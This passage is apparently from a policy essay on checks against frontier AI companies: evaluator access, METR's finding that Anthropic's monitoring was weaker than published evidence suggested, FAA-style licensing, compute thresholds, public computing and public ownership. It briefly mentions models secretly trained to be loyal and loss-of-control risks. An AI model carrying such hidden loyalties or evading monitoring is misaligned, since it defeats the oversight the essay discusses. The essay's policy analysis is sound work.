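Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Outsiders therefore know that the public version was too favourable, but they can't see the examples or judge how serious they were. Anthropic deserves some credit for giving a critic access and letting it publish an unfavourable assessment. A company with more to hide could refuse access or choose a less critical evaluator.

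A legal right of access would solve part of this problem. Without one, evaluators know that a company could refuse to work with them again after a harsh report. They would also need permission to take urgent findings straight to a regulator, because a redacted report published months later can't stop a release.

Embedded evaluators could reduce harm and limit how a company uses its power. They can find dangerous faults, and they could also notice a large lead that a company was hiding or signs that someone had trained a model to be secretly loyal. They would not reduce the company's market share, because their presence doesn't give anyone else the ability to build a frontier model.

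### Licences and the power to block a release

None of the checks in the accord or the state laws requires a company to stop. 張 reports that at a New York City Council hearing in October, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta would not promise to automatically hold back a model that had failed an independent safety test. A licensing system would take that decision away from the companies.

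Amodei models his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which has to approve an aircraft before airlines can fly it. A government agency, or private testers that the government authorises and inspects, would test models trained with more than a set amount of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other dangers worse. Officials could then block or reverse a release. In a June 2026 executive order, the Trump administration set up a government review of new frontier models, but it is voluntary.

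Aviation also shows the risk of relying on private testers. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 Max. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An approval can itself do harm if it leads airlines and passengers to trust a product that nobody independent has examined properly.

Delay is a serious objection to licensing. Certifying a new type of aircraft can take the FAA five to nine years, whereas developers replace their best AI models within months. If the best open-weight model is 93 days behind the leading public model, even a 60-day wait for testing before release would cut that lead to about a month. American companies facing the same wait would not lose ground to one another, but they could lose it to Chinese developers that never applied for a licence. Hospitals and software companies would also wait longer for models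 that could help them.

Meanwhile the company could keep using the blocked model. Its engineers might spend those two months having it write code and design its successor, while customers and rivals had only the previous version. A rule that prevents misuse by the public could therefore widen the gap between the company and everyone else. Regulators could close the loophole by licensing internal use too, but they would then have to supervise research inside private laboratories, which is far more intrusive than approving a product.

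Political abuse is also a danger. The US government had already excluded Anthropic from federal contracts after a dispute over military use, and an administration with a licensing power could punish a company more quietly by asking for one more test. Amodei wants officials to be able to block models only over the four risks, with protections against favouritism. Published test standards, a fixed time limit for decisions and a quick appeal to a court would help. It would be hard to make the appeal quick without requiring so much proof of danger that officials could never win.

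Licensing also costs small developers more in proportion to their size. Suppose the tests and paperwork for a model cost $20 million. That is 4 percent of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million a year, and about 0.03 percent for one that earns at Anthropic's rate. The state laws reduce this burden by exempting smaller companies from the heaviest duties. But a small company's model can be as dangerous as a large one's, so exempting it protects competition while somewhat reducing safety.

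A threshold based on computing power will also exempt more models as methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given ability halves every eight months, a model that takes 4 × 10²⁶ operations to train today will take only 10²⁶ in 16 months and no longer count as a frontier model under the state laws. California has planned for this by requiring its technology department to review the law's definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes, according to the California Legislature. A licensing law would need a similar review, preferably based on what a model can do.

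Of the remedies discussed so far, licensing could do the most to prevent a catastrophe, if the tests work. It is also the most likely to shift power in unwelcome ways, towards the officials who grant licences and the companies that can afford to wait for them.

### Public computing, public models and public ownership

A government can reduce a company's power by giving people an alternative. Konwinski compares AI with the early internet, which telephone and computer companies might have turned into a closed system. Researchers instead developed shared protocols that anyone could build on. The comparison supports his case for a publicly funded research commons only partly, because training a frontier model costs billions, far more than publishing a protocol.

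SB 53 created a body to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for California, but only if the state provides the money, according to a California Legislature analysis. New York is further ahead with Empire AI, a $500 million partnership between the state and private donors whose members include universities. The five largest American technology companies expected to invest $660 billion in 2026, or more than Empire AI's total cost every seven hours.

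With budgets like that, a public cluster can't compete with the leading laboratories, but researchers can use it to check the laboratories' work. New York's research centre plans to use Empire AI's computers to test models. This is probably the best use of limited public money, because it reduces harm and makes officials less dependent on what the companies tell them.

Some public institutions have also built models. In September 2025, two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open-weight model with publicly documented training data. It is far less capable than the best commercial models, but a school or government office could use such a model for routine work without depending on a foreign company, and researchers can study how its developers trained it. If a public model matched the best commercial ones, publishing its weights would spread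 power widely but make its dangerous abilities impossible to recall. A government that kept such a model secret would have exclusive access to a very capable system.

Public ownership stakes mainly give the public a share of a company's profits. In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel in return for grants and other funding. The government has no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board in most matters. A similar stake in an AI developer would bring in money without giving the public a say over what the company released.

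A government that owned 10 percent of each leading AI company might earn a modest sum from its shares. In Goldstein and Salib's scenario for 2045, competition holds the four leading companies to $100 billion in annual profit each. If they paid out all their profits, the government would receive $40 billion a year, or about $120 for every American. Its shares would be worth much more if one company became a monopoly and charged monopoly prices. The government would therefore have a financial reason to tolerate the market power it was supposed to restrain, and to hurry releases that raised the share price.

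The government could instead buy voting control, which would let it slow a company down directly but would also combine the power of a frontier developer with that of the state. Anyone who fears a leader using AI to seize power would find this worse than a private monopoly. Two safer options would be an independent fund that holds shares for citizens and individual investment accounts, which Amodei mentions as one way to support people if AI permanently reduces the demand for work. Both would spread the income from AI while leaving decisions about dangerous models to a regulator that doesn't profit from them.
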